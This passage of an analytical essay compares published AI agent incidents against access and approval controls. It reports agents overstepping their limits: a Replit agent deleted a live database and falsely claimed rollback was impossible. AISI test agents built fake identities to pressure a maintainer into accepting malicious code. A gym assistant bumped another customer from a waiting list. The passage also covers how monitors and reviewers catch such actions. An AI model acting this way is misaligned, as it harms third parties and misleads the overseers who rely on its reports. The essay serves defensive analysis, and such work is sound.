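A rollback then limited the harm. Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that a rollback was impossible until he found that it worked. The Stack criticises his "blithe acceptance" of the claim. He could have lost recoverable data by giving up too early, so information about backups should come from the system that stores them.

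### The AI Security Institute's test agents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives agents simulated networks to break into, to test how much the newest models could contribute to a cyberattack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one such test, with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

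AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the model providers' misuse filters. No agent broke out of its sandbox. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go far beyond its task. He contrasts it with a containment failure, in which the agent defeats the barriers around it, as models did in an OpenAI research evaluation that the company described in August 2026.

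The access was probably broader than the task required. NeuralTrust, a security company, says that agents could solve both simulated networks without the open internet, and AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. But a list of approved websites might not have been enough, because many security tools are on GitHub, where the agent also submitted its malicious code. To stop the worst action, AISI would have had to let agents download from GitHub but not log in or post.

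Separate identities inside AISI would have made little difference, because on GitHub the agent acted through accounts it had created itself. An identity restricts an agent only on systems that require it. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. This recreated the problem of shared service accounts, because several agents used the same account names.

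The behaviour began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff terminated every run within an hour. Because detection took days, an instant off switch would have saved only that last hour. A monitor that watched the agents as they worked could have flagged or blocked the actions much earlier, and AISI is now adding one.

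AISI had no gate of its own between the agents and the internet. The gate that worked belonged to the outside project, and AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid targeting people because it assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need the instruction. An instruction might have helped, although the one Lemkin gave his agent didn't stop it.

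### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. People planned the attack and an AI tool was only one of the means they used, so the incident is a test of the controls around such tools but provides little evidence of how agents behave on their own.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) both summarise Binance's own report. In June, the attackers compromised the computer of an engineer on the wallet team. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset his credentials. In September, they compromised a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On October 20, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control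 of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used credentials stolen from one developer to run a script from the other's computer against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets.

Neither article says what the AI tool was allowed to do or whose identity it used. If it had rights over other employees' systems, narrower rights might have stopped the attackers on October 20. That is a guess, but a later statement by co-chief executive He Yi makes it more plausible. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports He Yi as saying that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push and would cut staff access back to what each job needs. The article doesn't link those permissions to the theft.

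Better credentials would probably not have stopped the attackers, because they controlled both developers' computers. Binance could have tied each developer's credentials to that developer's computer, just as a certificate fingerprint ties a token to one agent. The signing service would then have refused one developer's credentials when they came from the other's computer, but the attackers could probably have used the right one. Short-lived credentials have the same weakness, because whoever controls a computer can often renew its credentials as the owner would.

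Expiry dates help more when a thief has only a copied token. In August 2025, attackers reached more than 700 organisations through tokens connected with Drift, a chat tool from the software company Salesloft. Okta, which sells a remedy for this problem, says those tokens should have been revoked months earlier. If it is right, automatic expiry would have left the attackers with much less access.

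At Binance, the attackers moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. An internal alert about large transfers reached staff, who suspended withdrawals, but The Straits Times reports that this alone couldn't stop every unauthorised movement. Binance had to develop new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations while the theft continued. Knight Capital had similarly lacked a procedure for disconnecting its router. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, and the exchange lost more than $26 million a minute on average.

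A cap on total outflows, enforced by a separate system, would probably have reduced the loss. A cap of $100 million in any 60 minutes, for example, would have limited the theft to at most $400 million in that time. Like Acme's refund caps, it could delay honest customers on a busy day, and it would be useless if the thieves could change it with the stolen credentials. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance has since rebuilt its systems and retired credentials connected with the affected engineers.

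### The gym's waiting list

Australian media reported a much smaller incident in August 2026. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) describes an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

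The article doesn't describe the assistant's permissions, but the assistant may have used its user's ordinary login on a booking system that failed to check what that login could change. If so, the user couldn't have reliably limited the assistant's rights at the gym. The booking system has to check on every request that a customer's login can change only that customer's bookings.

A confirmation box might not have helped either. If it had asked "Book the 6 pm class on Tuesday?", the user would have had no reason to refuse. The box would have had to show that somebody else would lose a place, and even then the person deciding would have been the one who gained from the booking. The gym needs its own gate to protect its other customers, because a gate run by the user protects the user. In AISI's case too, the person who refused the malicious code was responsible for the project it would have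 damaged.

### Incident against control

Azure SRE Agent performed a shutdown too early after a logging failure cut short its five safety checks. The incident belongs in the same comparison because Microsoft has described both the agent's job and the failure.

In the table, "might" and "probably" mark verdicts that depend on rights or systems the published accounts don't describe.

| Incident | Separate identity | Least privilege | Staged execution |
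|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No difference by itself | Would have prevented the deletion | Would have prevented it if the database had enforced the freeze |
| AISI, July 2026 | No difference on outside websites | Would have prevented the worst action if agents could download but not post | Could have held outgoing posts for review; an outside reviewer did stop the code |
| Gym, August 2026 | No difference | Would probably have prevented the harm if the gym had enforced it | Might have helped if the preview had shown the other customer |
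| Binance, October 2026 | Might have added an obstacle | Might have kept the attackers from the developers' systems | A separate cap would probably have reduced the loss |
| Azure SRE Agent | No difference | No difference | Would have prevented the shutdown if a program had required all five checks |

A separate identity would not have prevented any of these harms on its own, so an agent-identity product alone would not have stopped the Replit deletion. An identity mainly helps people find out what happened and cut off the right agent, and other controls depend on it.

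The causes also differ in how easily an organisation can remove them. Replit's agent and AISI's agents had access their work didn't require, so removing it takes little more than the effort of setting up the limits. Binance faced thieves who could present genuine credentials from genuine machines, and the most useful limits against them apply to everybody, including the rightful owner. Azure SRE Agent is harder to protect against because it had a valid identity and used a right it needed.

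### When the agent needs the right it misused

Microsoft couldn't have limited Azure SRE Agent's shutdown permission to the correct machines in advance, because a machine that is safe to shut down on Monday may not be on Tuesday. Only a check at the moment of the action can account for that.

Asking a person to approve every shutdown is expensive. Suppose an agent shuts down 1,000 machines a month, one of those shutdowns is a mistake, and a review takes two minutes. The cost of stopping a mistake is

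*review hours per mistake stopped = hours per review ÷ (share of actions that are mistakes × share of mistakes the reviewer catches)*

A reviewer who catches every mistake spends 33 hours for each one stopped. That rises to 67 hours if the reviewer catches half of them, and to 245 hours at the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's testers. A hospital might reasonably spend that much time to protect the machines that hold its patient records, but nobody would spend it on disposable test machines.

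A rule could have caught the Azure mistake with much less work for staff. The shutdown program would count the completed checks and refuse to proceed with fewer than five unless a person approved. If a check fails to finish in one shutdown out of 100, a person gets ten requests a month and spends 20 minutes in total on them. Each request can also list the missing checks, which makes it easier to judge than a bare command. When the logging service goes down, however, every shutdown needs a person's approval, probably while staff are already busy with the outage.

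This rule works because someone had already written down what a safe shutdown requires. If a machine is in the middle of the monthly payroll run and none of the five checks covers payroll, it can pass them all and the rule will allow the shutdown. A human reviewer might stop it, but only if they know about the payroll run or the approval screen shows what the machine is doing. A model reviewer has the same problem, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that such reviewers missed far fewer forbidden actions once the request stated its limits.

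For mistakes of this kind, an organisation probably gets more from making the action milder than from adding approvals. For example, the agent could pause a machine before shutting it down and wait to see whether anything else stops working. This doesn't help with payments or emails, so unless a person properly reviews nearly all of them, some wrong ones will get through.

Least privilege can still make a gate practical. An agent that builds an app may delete and recreate test data dozens of times a day. If test and live data share a database, a gate on every deletion would constantly interrupt the developer, and the one request that mattered would look like all the others. After Replit separated the two databases, test deletions could run without a gate, and the developer would only need to review the rare request to change live data.

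### How far the record can be trusted

Incident databases can get basic facts wrong. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the Replit deletion, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which is labelled "AI generated" and refers to permanent data loss. But Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked, and Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. Anyone relying on the entry would conclude that Replit had no usable backup, and might draw the wrong lesson about which control was missing.

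The agent's account isn't much better evidence. News reports repeated its statement that it had "panicked", and Tom's Hardware adds that it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. A model generates such explanations when asked, and they may have little to do with what caused the deletion. Masad promised a proper investigation, according to NDTV. Logs showing which calls the agent made, and with which credentials, would be more useful than any apology.

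Published incidents are also a poor sample because they are mostly large, strange or embarrassing. A gate that blocks a deletion doesn't get reported. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, but there is no public breakdown of which controls stopped them. Dividing the one theft by 58 wouldn't give a failure rate either, because the threats surely differed in seriousness and the company may have missed others. This selection may hide the most evidence about separate identities, because when several agents share an account and nobody can work out which one acted, there may never be a clear enough story to publish.

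AISI's report, unusually, gives the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and in 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates apply to a hard hacking task with the misuse filters off and the internet open. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by the intended route. An office agent would probably behave this way much less often, but the report gives no basis for estimating how much less. AISI is now searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. It found this case because the agent's use of Tor set off an alert, which an ordinary connection might not have done.

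After a deletion, anyone can name the check that would have stopped it, but the company had to choose beforehand among hundreds of possible checks, most of which would never have stopped anything. A fairer test is whether a rule that people already accepted would have required the control. By that test, the verdict on Replit holds up well. Lemkin recalled in a post that the first rule his technical chief taught him was never to touch the production database, and that they followed it even in 2005. Azure SRE Agent's five checks were also written down before the failure.

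The verdict on AISI is more mixed. It already had tighter network controls elsewhere, but it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. Few people would have thought in advance to protect the gym's waiting list from a customer's software.

"Would have prevented" also means only that a control would have blocked the route taken. AISI's agent kept looking for other ways to finish its task, and determined people do the same. Binance closed one route in June by replacing the first engineer's computer and resetting his credentials, but the attackers came back in September through his colleague.
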